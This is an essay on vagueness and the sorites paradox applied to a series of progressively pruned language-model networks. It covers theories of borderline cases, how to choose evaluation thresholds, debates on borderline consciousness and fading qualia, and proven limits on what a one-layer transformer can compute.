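The last row of the table looks like the sharp line that Fine wanted to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that it is true that some step makes the difference, but there is no particular step of which this is true. Fine compares this to ambiguity. If John went fishing, "John went to the bank" is true when "bank" means a river bank and false when it means a money bank. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both readings, though neither half is true on both.

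Michael Tye objects that an ambiguous sentence has no truth value until somebody picks a reading. On that view, we can say at most that the statement about some step would be true if people made "understands" precise. Fine had already tried to separate vagueness from ambiguity by comparing an ambiguous sentence to several pictures on top of one another, and a vague one to a single unfinished picture with notes for its completion. This may explain why we can consider all the completions at once, but a true "some" statement with no true example is still odd.

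Fine himself later gave up the theory. According to the Stanford entry on vagueness, he now thinks that a judge must suspend judgement somewhere in a series like this one, but that no particular case requires it. On this view, network 12,000 is borderline only as part of a range, and someone who considered it alone would not face a borderline case. Williamson objects that the logic this view requires rules out many harmless inferences.

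### Losing a little truth at every step

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "understands arithmetic" is completely true of network 7,000, completely false of network 17,000, and steadily less true of the networks in between. If we take every thousandth network from 7,000 to 17,000, we have eleven networks, and the degree to which "understands arithmetic" is true of them falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.

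A common rule, from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives the degree $v$ of a conditional as

$$v(\text{if } A \text{ then } B) = \min(1,\ 1 - v(A) + v(B))$$

If $A$ is true to degree 0.6 and $B$ to degree 0.5, the conditional "if $A$ then $B$" is true to degree 0.9. All ten conditionals have degree 0.9, but the conclusion, that network 17,000 understands arithmetic, has degree 0. In the full series, each of the 10,000 steps lowers the degree of truth by only 0.0001, so the conditionals have degree 0.9999. That would explain why we accept them, even though the small drops add up to a fall from 1 to 0.

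The definition of a valid argument determines whether the fault lies in the premises or the reasoning. If a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, the heap argument is valid, but its conditionals aren't completely true. Machina proposed that the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. By that definition the argument is invalid, because every premise has a truth value of at least 0.9 and the conclusion has a truth value of 0.

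On this theory, it is half true that network 12,000 understands arithmetic. That network also solves about half the problems, but the degree of truth is not the same as the test score. Network 7,000 may miss one problem in ten, and it may still be completely true that it understands arithmetic.

Fine's main objection is that degree theories ignore the connections between borderline statements. On the usual rules, "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "and" takes the lower of two degrees. Network 12,000 understands to degree 0.5 and network 13,000 to degree 0.4. "Network 12,000 doesn't understand" therefore also has degree 0.5, and "network 13,000 understands but network 12,000 doesn't" has degree 0.4. But network 13,000 is the worse of the two, so that last statement should be completely false. The rules don't account for this because they use only the degrees of the two parts.

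Dorothy Edgington's version of the theory avoids this result because the degree of a compound statement doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts. If degrees combine as probabilities do, the statement about networks 13,000 and 12,000 can have degree 0. But the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities also add up. For each of the 10,000 steps, it is true to degree 0.0001 that this step makes the difference, so it is completely true that some step does. The degree theorist then has the same odd result as the supervaluationist.

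Degree theory also has difficulty justifying its exact numbers, since nothing in our use of "understands" seems to make the degree for network 12,000 exactly 0.5 rather than 0.52. The theory replaces one implausible sharp line with a great many, and Mark Sainsbury complains that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford entry on vagueness replies that modelling a circle with a few straight lines is a bad idea too, but a polygon with more sides comes closer to a circle. A degree theorist can therefore treat the exact numbers as part of the model, provided she doesn't present them as measurements.

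### A line that moves with the judge

Contextualists explain why the conditionals seem true by describing what happens to someone who goes through the series. Suppose an evaluator starts at network 0 and switches to "doesn't understand" at network 13,000. According to Diana Raffman's early theory, the evaluator's standard changes at that moment. She would now also deny that network 12,999 and the several hundred before it understand, although she has just said that they do. She therefore never treats two neighbours differently by the same standard. Each conditional seems true while she considers its two networks together, because the line moves so that it never falls between them. But the whole argument works only if the standard stays fixed, and by any fixed standard one of the conditionals is false.

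The standard in force determines what she may say about network 12,000. Stewart Shapiro, another contextualist, thinks competent speakers can decide borderline cases either way, as long as their audience accepts their decision.

The line may also depend on whether the engineer is removing layers or restoring them. If the engineer restores them, the evaluator starts with "doesn't understand" and may keep saying it until network 11,000. Psychologists call this persistence of the earlier judgement hysteresis, and Raffman and two psychologists found it in an experiment. However, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, mainly found the reverse. They showed people coloured squares between green and blue, or between yellow and orange, and people tended to switch early from the starting colour to the other. An evaluator who behaved like that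 would switch sooner in both directions, perhaps at network 11,000 when the engineer removes layers and at network 13,000 when the engineer restores them. Raffman's *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* reports both patterns. Nobody knows which pattern judgements about networks would follow, so a laboratory that asks people for such judgements should vary the order.

A recent theory related to contextualism keeps the meaning of the word fixed. Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, assumes that an observer who watches two successive stages always gives them the same verdict, so the verdict can change only while the observer isn't watching. An evaluator who says yes to network 12,400 before lunch and no to network 12,900 afterward has changed her mind without seeing any single step make the difference. This plausibly explains how a person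 gets through the series, but it is less helpful for a program that checks all 32,001 networks without a break, because somebody still has to tell the program what counts as understanding.

Critics of contextualism also try to keep the standard from shifting. Sainsbury suggests presenting the conditionals in an apparently random order, so that nobody feels pressure to adjust the standard. Jason Stanley uses the sentence "if that network understands arithmetic, then that one does too, and if that one does, then that one does too", and so on, where the word "too" seems to require the same meaning throughout. Raffman replies that it doesn't, since we can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea" without measuring both by one standard. This answers Stanley better than it answers Sainsbury, and it doesn't address the complaint that an argument can be bad even if nobody ever goes through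 it.

Raffman has since abandoned the idea that vagueness is a kind of sensitivity to context, according to *Unruly Words*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2014 book. She now thinks that a vague word has many permissible stopping places even in a single context. One competent evaluator may stop at network 11,000 and another at network 12,500, and neither makes a mistake. The general premise is false for both because each has to stop somewhere, but the place is arbitrary, so neither can insist that the other stop elsewhere.

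### A word that applies to nothing

The early Peter Unger rejected the first premise, that network 0 understands arithmetic. His argument in *Why There Are No People* begins with an invented word. Someone points to an oddly shaped object and calls it a "nacknick". She explains that anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but anything that differs a great deal is not. These instructions make some object both a nacknick and not a nacknick, because a long enough series of minute differences adds up to a large one. The word is inconsistent, like "perfectly square triangle", so nothing can be a nacknick.

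Unger thinks that the word "person" applies to nothing, and the same is presumably true of "understands arithmetic". On this view, Network 12,000 doesn't understand arithmetic, but neither does the full model or any mathematician. The view therefore doesn't support doubts about whether language models in particular understand arithmetic.

Much depends on whether the meanings of ordinary words include the rule that a minute difference never changes whether the word applies. The instructions for "nacknick" include this rule explicitly, but no teacher tells a child that a tiny loss of ability never ends understanding. Unger answers that the instructions only make explicit what we otherwise learn implicitly. But we could instead have learned that tiny differences rarely matter, which is consistent. Unger also claims that only a miracle could stop the heap argument from showing that ordinary things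 don't exist. *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979) replies that no miracle is needed if some statements are neither true nor false.

The theory also risks undermining itself, because if there are no people, nobody has ever put forward an argument, including Unger. He admits the paradox and takes it as a sign of "an intellectual need to begin anew" with better words. Braun and Sider defend a milder view in *Vague, So Untrue*. They agree that vague sentences are untrue but reject Unger's claim that our words mostly fail to apply to anything in the world.

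### No sharp start to the borderline region

Adding a borderline category replaces one sharp line with two. For example, if networks up to 8,000 understand arithmetic, those from 8,001 to 16,000 are borderline, and the rest don't understand, then there are sharp lines after 8,000 and after 16,000. If one small step can't turn a network that understands into one that doesn't, it is hard to see how one can turn a network that clearly understands into a borderline one. "Clearly understands" has borderline cases of its own, and "borderline" may too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

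Epistemicists can treat higher-order vagueness as more ignorance of the same kind. Suppose the line is at network 11,482 and knowledge needs a margin of 100 networks. Then we can know that networks up to 11,382 understand, but we can know that we know this only for networks up to 11,282. The point where our knowledge ends is as hard to locate as the point where understanding ends. This account is consistent, but it implies a whole series of hidden lines, which is a problem for anyone who already found one hard to believe.

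Supervaluationists rely on a range of permissible lines, which must start and end somewhere. If the earliest permissible line falls just after network 8,000, then network 8,000 is the last one for which "it understands" is true, and the boundary is exact. Fine therefore allows "permissible" to be vague as well, which makes "true" vague. Williamson argues that truth on every permissible line then lacks properties that truth should have, though Rosanna Keefe has defended the theory on this point.

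In the degree theory, network 7,000 was the last with a degree of exactly 1. That number was chosen for the example, but any assignment of degrees has some last network at 1. Michael Tye responded to a similar problem for theories with three truth values by describing the theory itself in vague language. Contextualists have to say where an evaluator's freedom to decide begins, and one of them, Scott Soames, accepts boundaries between definite and borderline cases. The problem is most awkward for nihilists, who hold that vague words apply to nothing. If "vague" is itself vague, then it también applies to nothing, so no word is vague, and nihilists can no longer say which words apply to nothing.

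Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists, because nobody talks about borderline borderline cases in everyday life. Its defenders answer that people rarely say "a million million" either, and the phrase still makes sense. Even if the doubters are right, a laboratory that announces an exact borderline region needs a reason for where the region begins and ends, and its evaluators are unlikely to start disagreeing at precisely one network.

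### How much ability, and which abilities

The series has so far used a single scale, the share of problems solved. But a word can also be vague about which features count, as in William Alston's example of "religion". *The good, the bad, and the ugly* contrasts such words, which involve several criteria, with "bald", which describes a single continuum. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them.

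"Understands arithmetic" is vague about both how much skill is required and how much each skill counts. Suppose one pruned network gets 90% of plain sums right but only 30% of word problems, while another gets 50% of the sums and 80% of the word problems. If the two tests count equally, the second network scores higher, 65% to 60%. If sums count twice as much, the first scores higher, 70% to 60%. Setting a more exact pass mark wouldn't determine which network understands arithmetic better, and we could agree on the weights without knowing where to put the pass mark.

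A supervaluationist can let the permissible meanings of "understands" vary in the weights they give to different aspects of understanding, as well as in their cut-offs, so that "this network understands arithmetic better than that one" can be neither true nor false. A simple degree theory has more trouble allowing this, because it measures each network's understanding with a number between 0 and 1, and any two such numbers are either equal or in a definite order. An epistemicist has to suppose that our usage fixes exact weights as well as an exact cut-off, even though nobody can find out what they are.

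The two kinds of doubt call for different responses. Evaluators who disagree about how high a score has to be could settle on a range. If they disagree about whether word problems matter at all, averaging their verdicts would hide that dispute, so it is better to publish the scores separately.

### A blurred line and a real difference

The two ends of a series can really differ even if no sharp line separates them, though some people infer otherwise. Nobody can name the second when day becomes night, but it is dark at midnight and light at noon. Similarly, network 0 solves nearly every problem and network 32,000 solves almost none.

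An enthusiast about AI may use the sorites inference to argue that even the last network understands a little, and a sceptic may use it to argue that the full model understands no more than the last network. Only a nihilist would refuse to apply the word "understand" differently to these two networks, and even a nihilist can accept that their scores differ. A gradual decline doesn't show that every network has some understanding, because a quantity can fall gradually and still reach zero.

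### Choosing a threshold for a purpose

Beall's *Vague Intensions* describes the conflict behind the debate. Vague words seem to have no cut-offs, but they are useful for marking real distinctions, which seems to require cut-offs. Someone who has to decide which networks to use can't wait for philosophers to resolve this, and none of their theories would give her a way to find the line, so she has to choose one. Even epistemicists, who believe in an exact line, think it is impossible to locate.

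The right threshold depends on what the network is for. Suppose a company wants a network to mark homework, and each correct mark saves 10 cents while each wrong one costs $2 in complaints. The network pays for itself only if it is right more than about 95.2% of the time, the rate at which savings equal costs. Another company wants a network to give hints in a puzzle game, where a wrong hint costs only as much as a right one earns, so any accuracy above 50% is enough. The companies can agree about what each network can do and still choose different thresholds.

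A choice like this is legitimate if the people making it say that it is a choice. As the Stanford entry on vagueness explains, speakers can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen by intending it. Other people will take them to be using the word in a special way for a special purpose, and if they admit this, they don't have to defend the exact cut-off. A good cut-off is still simple and useful, and it usually falls among the borderline cases, so it doesn't reclassify clear ones. The homework company's 95.2% would exclude some networks that everyone agrees understand arithmetic, so the company would do better to call its standard "accurate enough for marking". The game company's 50% falls near network 12,000, among the disputed cases, so calling the networks that pass "networks that understand arithmetic" would distort the meaning of "understand" less.

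Russell objected that a definition can't remove vagueness if its own words are vague. But Sorensen (1988), in *Precisification by Means of Vague Predicates*, argues that vague terms can define some precise ones. A laboratory can largely avoid the issue by specifying the test problems, the grading program and the required score in advance.

Legal philosophers make a similar distinction about drunk driving. Hrafn Asgeirsson concedes that in a borderline case a judge is no better than anyone else at answering "is this drunk driving?". But someone who knows what the legislators intended may be better at answering "should this count as drunk driving?". The useful question about network 12,000 is likewise whether it should count as understanding arithmetic for a given purpose, and the people who know that purpose are in the best position to answer it.

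Reporting a chosen cutoff as a discovery is a mistake. Suppose a laboratory sets its pass mark at 80%, and network 9,300 is the last to reach it. The laboratory has discovered which network is the last to score 80%. If it announces that understanding ends there, it presents its own choice of pass mark as a fact about networks. With a pass mark of 70%, it would have named a different network on the same evidence.

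## If understanding requires consciousness

Someone who agrees with Searle that understanding a sentence means consciously grasping it may expect a shrinking network to stop understanding at a point we don't choose. A company can choose its own pass mark for a program that marks homework, but it is much harder to see how anyone could choose the point at which a system stops having experiences.

"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to feel a pinch. Many philosophers who accept that there are borderline heaps deny that anything could be borderline conscious. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all.

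Suppose Simon is right, and that in the series of 32,001 networks the full model is conscious and the last network is not. Then a single step ends consciousness. It doesn't follow that a single step ends understanding, because consciousness might be necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Simon grants that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. It could also be vague whether a conscious network grasps a sum or has only a dim impression of it. Understanding would end exactly where consciousness does only if the last conscious network still clearly understood.

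### Arguments that consciousness is sharp

Michael Antony argues in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) that we can conceive of borderline cases of a concept only if it meets certain conditions, and that "conscious state" fails some of them. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, explains the idea with baldness. Anyone who fully grasps "bald" can imagine a row of people with less and less hair, from clearly not bald to clearly bald. The concept "conscious" has no counterpart to the amount of hair. Having a point of view can't serve as one, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of neurons or layers can't either, because our ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about what consciousness depends on.

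Schwitzgebel replies that this may show only that we grasp the concept imperfectly. In 1500, people understood gold and life poorly. They might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that life had a sharp boundary, when the reverse is closer to the truth. Their words still referred to gold and living things. Antony also suggests that our concept of consciousness might become graded as we learn more.

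Simon finds Antony's conditions faulty and argues instead that every borderline case must have a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. "Five feet ten" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary-sized European men. His other premise is that zombies are conceivable, where a zombie is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. If they are, no physical description of a system lets even a perfectly competent speaker rule out that it is definitely a zombie. She would have to rule that out to see that the system is a borderline case of consciousness, so no physical description can show her that it is one. Simon's list of descriptions that fail includes a series of systems of decreasing functional complexity, and an engineer produces such a series by fading out layers.

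Simon thinks descriptions of experience don't show that consciousness lacks a sharp cutoff. Someone may drift slowly off to sleep, or listen to a sound fade until she isn't sure she hears it, but both experiences are consistent with a sharp cutoff that she fails to notice.

The weak point is the requirement that a competent speaker could always be shown why a case is borderline. If consciousness depends on physical processes in a way we don't yet understand, there may well be borderline cases that no description would help us recognise. Schwitzgebel therefore accuses both Antony and Simon of inferring too quickly that such cases don't exist from our failure to characterise them.

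Michael Tye once defended borderline consciousness, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), but he rejects it in a 2021 book. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, describes the paradox that worried him. If consciousness depends on a physical state that comes in degrees, such as the sharing of information across the brain, it should have borderline cases. Yet Tye thinks we can't conceive of a borderline case, and that the best explanation for this is that there are none.

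Tye's solution is that every basic particle has a simple, contentless kind of consciousness, which he calls "consciousness*". An animal has experiences when this property passes from its particles to states that represent the world and are "poised" to guide action. A rock has no such states, so the rock as a whole has no experiences. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is poised, and the reviewer objects that this makes the point of transfer look as arbitrary as the sharp line that Tye thought physicalists couldn't justify. The same problem arises for the faded networks, since a fading layer guides the network's answers a little less at every step.

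The reviewer also doubts that we should trust the feeling that consciousness is all or nothing. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said the same of life because they thought living things contained a vital force. We no longer believe in a vital force, and we now call viruses borderline cases of life. Tye answers that a similar change in our concept of consciousness would mean that experience had never existed, which is absurd. But the reviewer suggests only that we wrongly associate experience with something non-physical, and experience could survive that correction.

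Geoffrey Hall uses the logic of vagueness to reply to Antony and Simon. According to the reviewer's summary, Hall explores how vagueness in consciousness might spread to our knowledge of it and prevent anyone from definitely knowing a borderline case. If so, we should expect to be unable to produce a convincing example whether or not borderline cases exist.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel's own argument starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp boundary separates conscious systems from the rest, or some cases are borderline. He defends borderline cases by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

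Philosophers who say that nothing is conscious usually mean that the concept of consciousness is defective. They still need another concept for what an awake person has and a stone lacks, and we can ask whether that concept has a sharp boundary.

Panpsychists, who say that everything is conscious, have a similar problem with combinations. If every collection of particles has a consciousness of its own, each particle in your body belongs to perhaps $10^{10^{79}}$ conscious systems. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some collections are conscious, but then they need a boundary between those and the rest. Panpsychism also wouldn't help much with the networks, because if the last network and the desk its computer sits on are both conscious, consciousness can't be what distinguishes the networks that understand.

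A sharp boundary could involve a large change, as when water freezes and many of its properties change together, or a tiny one. If consciousness switched on with a large change, we should expect memory, attention, self-knowledge and brain activity to change together at the boundary. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that they always do, whether people are falling asleep, going under anaesthesia or developing before birth. A defender of a sharp boundary can say that consciousness switches on while almost nothing else changes, but then consciousness hardly matters to what we think or do. In the series of faded networks, test scores never fall noticeably in one step, so a network would have to lose its conscious grasp of arithmetic while still doing arithmetic about as well as before.

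On the other version, the boundary separates no experience from the least possible experience, as when a visual field shrinks to a grey dot and the dot goes out. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because having one penny is discretely different from having no money but makes almost no difference to what you can buy. It is hard to find anything with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has visual experience at all, that experience is presumably complex too. The same goes for ants and snails, and the search for something simpler leads most of the way to panpsychism. A network that still solves half of a large set of arithmetic problems is also unlikely to have only the least possible experience.

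This leaves borderline cases, if consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes. Most theories of that kind tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. Schwitzgebel concedes that someone certain that borderline cases are impossible can instead reject the assumption that consciousness depends on ordinary processes.

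### Trying to imagine a borderline case

If we try to imagine being a borderline conscious snail, we either imagine some faint sensation, which is already an experience, or imagine nothing. Schwitzgebel accepts this but says the attempt is incoherent, because we are asking what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. This is like refusing to believe in borderline shades of green until we find one that perfectly matches a sample of definite green.

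The review of Tye's book draws on Nagel's idea that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a similar state. If so, a successful attempt to imagine a borderline experience would itself be only borderline conscious.

We can still think about borderline cases of consciousness from the outside. Suppose we knew that a brain is conscious when its system for sharing information reaches a certain size, and not conscious when that system is 1,000 units smaller. We could then study brains that were 360 or 742 units short. Without such a theory, Schwitzgebel can only suggest where to look. People usually see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before a masking pattern replaces it, and usually don't see one that appears for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure, and perhaps their perception of some of those images is borderline conscious. He doesn't commit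 to this or any other example.

His answer to the charge that borderline consciousness is inconceivable only removes an objection. The case for borderline consciousness depends on the drawbacks of the other three options, which readers who find panpsychism attractive will weigh differently.

### Partial broadcast in machines

Schwitzgebel argues in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026) that if machines can be conscious at all, borderline cases of consciousness may be more common among them than among people.

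He begins with global workspace theory, the view that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version, the broadcast is nearly all or nothing. The sound of a distant car horn either "ignites" and becomes available for speech, planning and long-term memory, or it stays in the auditory system. Borderline cases of consciousness would then be rare in people.

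But engineers have no particular reason to build machines this way. A robot might send some information to the part that controls walking and other information to the part that controls speech, with few connections between them. Some of its information could be available to half its processes, and it might even be indeterminate whether the robot had a workspace. Schwitzgebel thinks most other theories of consciousness allow the same result. Integrated information theory is an exception, because its axioms require a sharp boundary.

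Fading out a transformer's layers might produce cases of this kind. It is debatable whether the residual stream counts as a workspace. If it does, the earlier layers would keep writing to it while the later ones did less and less with what they read. The theory doesn't specify how much the later layers must use what they read.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument about consciousness in a gradual series concerns a human brain. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) uses it to defend the principle that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causal connections among its inputs, internal states and outputs. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.

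In a later version the series begins with a man called Dave, who is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. At the other end is Robot, which has silicon chips where Dave has neurons. The argument assumes the opposite of what Chalmers wants to prove and tries to reduce it to absurdity:

1. Suppose that Robot has the same functional organisation as Dave but isn't conscious.
2. We can get from Dave to Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, so every system in between behaves exactly as Dave does.
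3. Somewhere along the way consciousness disappears, either suddenly or by fading.
4. It is very implausible that it disappears suddenly.
5. It is very implausible that it fades.
6. Robot is therefore probably conscious after all.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron with a chip could take Dave from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. A surgeon could then switch his experience on and off by swapping the neuron and chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, at a point that seems arbitrary.

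If consciousness fades along the series, a system about halfway along, called Joe, has only faint experience. The uniforms that look bright red to Dave look tepid pink to Joe, who hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe says everything Dave says, including praise for the bright uniforms and complaints about the noise. If judgement depends on functional organisation, he even judges that his experiences are vivid. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious, rational being with nothing wrong with its thinking could be so mistaken about its own experience.

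Searle had suggested that such a patient might think "I'm going totally blind" but be unable to say it, and instead hear his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for this thought to occur, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are copying the rest. People who deny their own blindness after brain damage are a harder case for him, because they do seem to be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers sets them aside, arguing that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If Joe's introspection is wrong every time he uses it, it is natural to say that something is wrong with him, even though his functional organisation is the same as Dave's.

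Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument, because he doesn't assume that replacing one neuron never ends consciousness. He allows that consciousness might fade gradually, so that one replacement removes the last trace of a very faint experience. He objects that Joe would be a strange creature however gradual the replacements that led to him.

### A third possibility for Joe

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) accepts that Joe as Chalmers describes him is implausible, but says that vagueness allows a different description. On this description, it is indeterminate whether Joe has exactly Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, including a faint one, so it is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all.

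Mogensen motivates this with a biological theory of consciousness. Suppose that Dave's experience is a certain pattern of activity across his whole brain. As the surgeon works, the pattern stays the same and only the material changes, so it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze bit by bit with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else.

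On a supervaluationist view, we can't truly say that any particular replacement ends Dave's experience, so in that sense his experience doesn't disappear suddenly. There is also no definitely conscious being who is badly wrong about what he feels. Joe may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but so does Robot, and Chalmers's principle about accurate self-knowledge applies only to conscious beings.

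The order in which the surgeon works could undermine this. If she starts with all the neurons that carry visual information, the rest of Joe's brain is untouched, so it seems that he should have Dave's experience without the visual part and fail to notice that he is blind. To avoid this result, Mogensen needs an assumption he calls neural holism, which is that the parts of a brain-wide pattern produce experience only because they belong to a pattern of that kind. The untouched neurons then can't produce the rest of Dave's experience on their own. Joe has all of Dave's experience if the whole pattern counts as brain activity, and none of it otherwise.

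Epistemicists can't use the first part of this reply, because they think that one particular replacement does end Dave's experience. Mogensen offers them a comparison with handwriting. Someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence to read, it describes socks of the same bright yellow. An experience might likewise wear away while still representing a game as loud and colourful as before, until it represents nothing. Joe wouldn't notice it wearing away, because when we attend to an experience we mostly find ourselves attending to what it represents.

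Each part of this reply depends on contestable claims. The first part requires that there be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, reject. Mogensen answers that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness is sharp comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false. The comparison with handwriting requires that a vivid experience can end at a single step, and that we rarely notice features of an experience apart from what it represents.

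Neural holism is a more disputable assumption, since a defender of biological theories can consistently reject it. Some neuroscientists hold that activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, which is hard to reconcile with holism. But if they are right, people may have experiences that they can't report or introspect, which would undermine Chalmers's claim that Joe would know what he was feeling. Chalmers also accepts a form of holism, with some reservations, so he is poorly placed to attack Mogensen on this point.

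Even if Mogensen's reply succeeds, it shows only that someone who believes silicon can't support consciousness can describe the series without absurdity.

### A smooth equation with a sudden drop

Sebastián and Martínez defend a sudden disappearance in another way. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024) they warn against assuming that an abrupt change always needs an abrupt cause. In many systems the important thing is where the system settles, and this can change abruptly when the underlying conditions change smoothly. Mogensen gives the equation they use as an illustration:

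$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

$H$ is the vividness of a person's experience, and $L$ corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. $H$ settles where the right-hand side of the equation is zero. When $L$ is 0, a vivid experience settles at $H = 1$. If $L$ falls to −0.24, $H$ falls to about 0.77, and at −0.25 it is about 0.71. Below −0.25, $H$ can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron can make it fall from about 0.71 to zero.

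Mogensen objects that the paper gives no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. Even if it does, $H$ passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether that takes a millisecond or a week. The smaller the final step below −0.25, the longer $H$ stays near 0.71 before it drops. The abrupt change is in the stability of a level of vividness, and a person with an unstable but positive $H$ is still conscious.

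Chalmers had made a similar point in 1995. If experience passes through intermediate values, then someone briefly has a faint experience and calls it vivid, as Joe does. A momentary mistake is perhaps easier to accept than one that lasts for years, but the model doesn't eliminate it.

### Why pruning is a different case

Layer pruning is more like brain damage than like Dave's operation. Dave's series preserves behaviour, and Joe is a puzzle only because he says and judges everything Dave does. Chalmers has no objection to experience fading when a system's functioning changes too. Someone dozing off doesn't believe she is wide awake, and a dog, whose experience of colour is poorer than ours, also tells fewer colours apart. If a language model had experiences and lost them along with its layers, its answers would change as well. Its experience could therefore fade without leaving it rational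 but hopelessly wrong about itself, so the argument gives no reason to think a pruned network keeps whatever consciousness the full one had.

Mogensen's description of Joe doesn't apply to pruning either. He can say that Joe definitely has no experience other than Dave's because the pattern of activity stays the same while the material changes. Pruning changes the pattern instead of the material. Mogensen says that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex have a different brain-wide pattern from sighted people, and a correspondingly different experience. A conscious network that lost layers might similarly have a series of different experiences, some simpler than others.

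A pruned network might also report its experience differently, but this would be poor evidence that the experience had changed. The halved Llama3-8B favours one option on every multiple-choice question, so if we asked whether its experience was (A) vivid, (B) faint or (C) absent, it would presumably choose the same letter whatever the truth was. The full model's answer wouldn't be much better evidence, because the model learned to write about experience from text by people who have it.

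Chalmers's argument fits better when an engineer moves a model's layers one at a time to another make of chip, since the answers stay the same throughout. But while we know that Dave is conscious at the start, nobody knows this about Llama, so even in this case the argument could show only that the copy is conscious if the original was.

Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't require behaviour to stay the same, so it does apply to pruning. Someone who believes that the full model consciously understands, that the network with no layers isn't conscious, and that consciousness depends on some graded process should expect borderline cases between the two. For that person, the boundary of understanding is as vague in Searle's sense of the word as it is when understanding means reliable performance.

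## What a single layer can compute

Mathematicians can partly answer whether a single layer could understand anything. If understanding a kind of question means answering it reliably, then a layer of a certain size can't understand questions that no layer of that size can answer correctly. We don't need a theory of vagueness to draw this conclusion.

"A single layer" can mean a one-layer network, which has only an embedding table, one layer and an output table, like the network that learned to add modulo 113. It can also mean an inner layer, such as the twentieth layer of Llama 3 8B, which works on what the previous nineteen have added to the residual stream. Or it can mean a looped layer, whose output becomes its next input, perhaps dozens of times. Most of the proved limits apply only to one-layer networks.

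### Copying what came next

The best-known limit concerns an exact version of continuing a repeated sequence. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines this task. For each token in a string, the network must find the last earlier occurrence of the same token and output the token that came after it. If there was no earlier occurrence, it must output a blank.

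In the string "d a b c a d b a", the last token is "a". The last earlier "a" is at position 5, and "d" came after it, so the correct output at the end is "d". As we saw earlier, two layers can do this with one attention head each. The first layer's head leaves a note of the previous token at each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | a | b | c | a | d | b | a |
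| Note from the first layer | none | after d | after a | after b | after c | after a | after d | after b |

The second-layer head at position 8 searches for notes that read "after a". It finds them at positions 3 and 6 and copies the token at the later position, "d".

A one-layer network can't use this method, because its heads search before the notes exist. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in general terms. One layer compares each token with the rest of the string only once, while two layers can make a second comparison that uses the results of the first.

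The second layer in this example is an inner layer. It solves the task in one step, using the notes from the first layer. Without the first layer, it would receive only the bare tokens and have no notes to match.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one. Such a network could find earlier occurrences of "on the" and count which tokens came next.

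### A message from Alice to Bob

A one-layer network could instead use its heads to carry a large part of the string to the last position, where the feed-forward step could work out the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that this requires a layer whose size grows with the length of the string.

Their proof uses a game in which Alice has a row of $k$ bits and Bob has a number $i$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the $i$-th bit. Since Alice doesn't know $i$, her message has to be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different rows would produce the same message. Those rows differ somewhere, say at the second bit, so when Bob's number is 2 he would be wrong about one of them.

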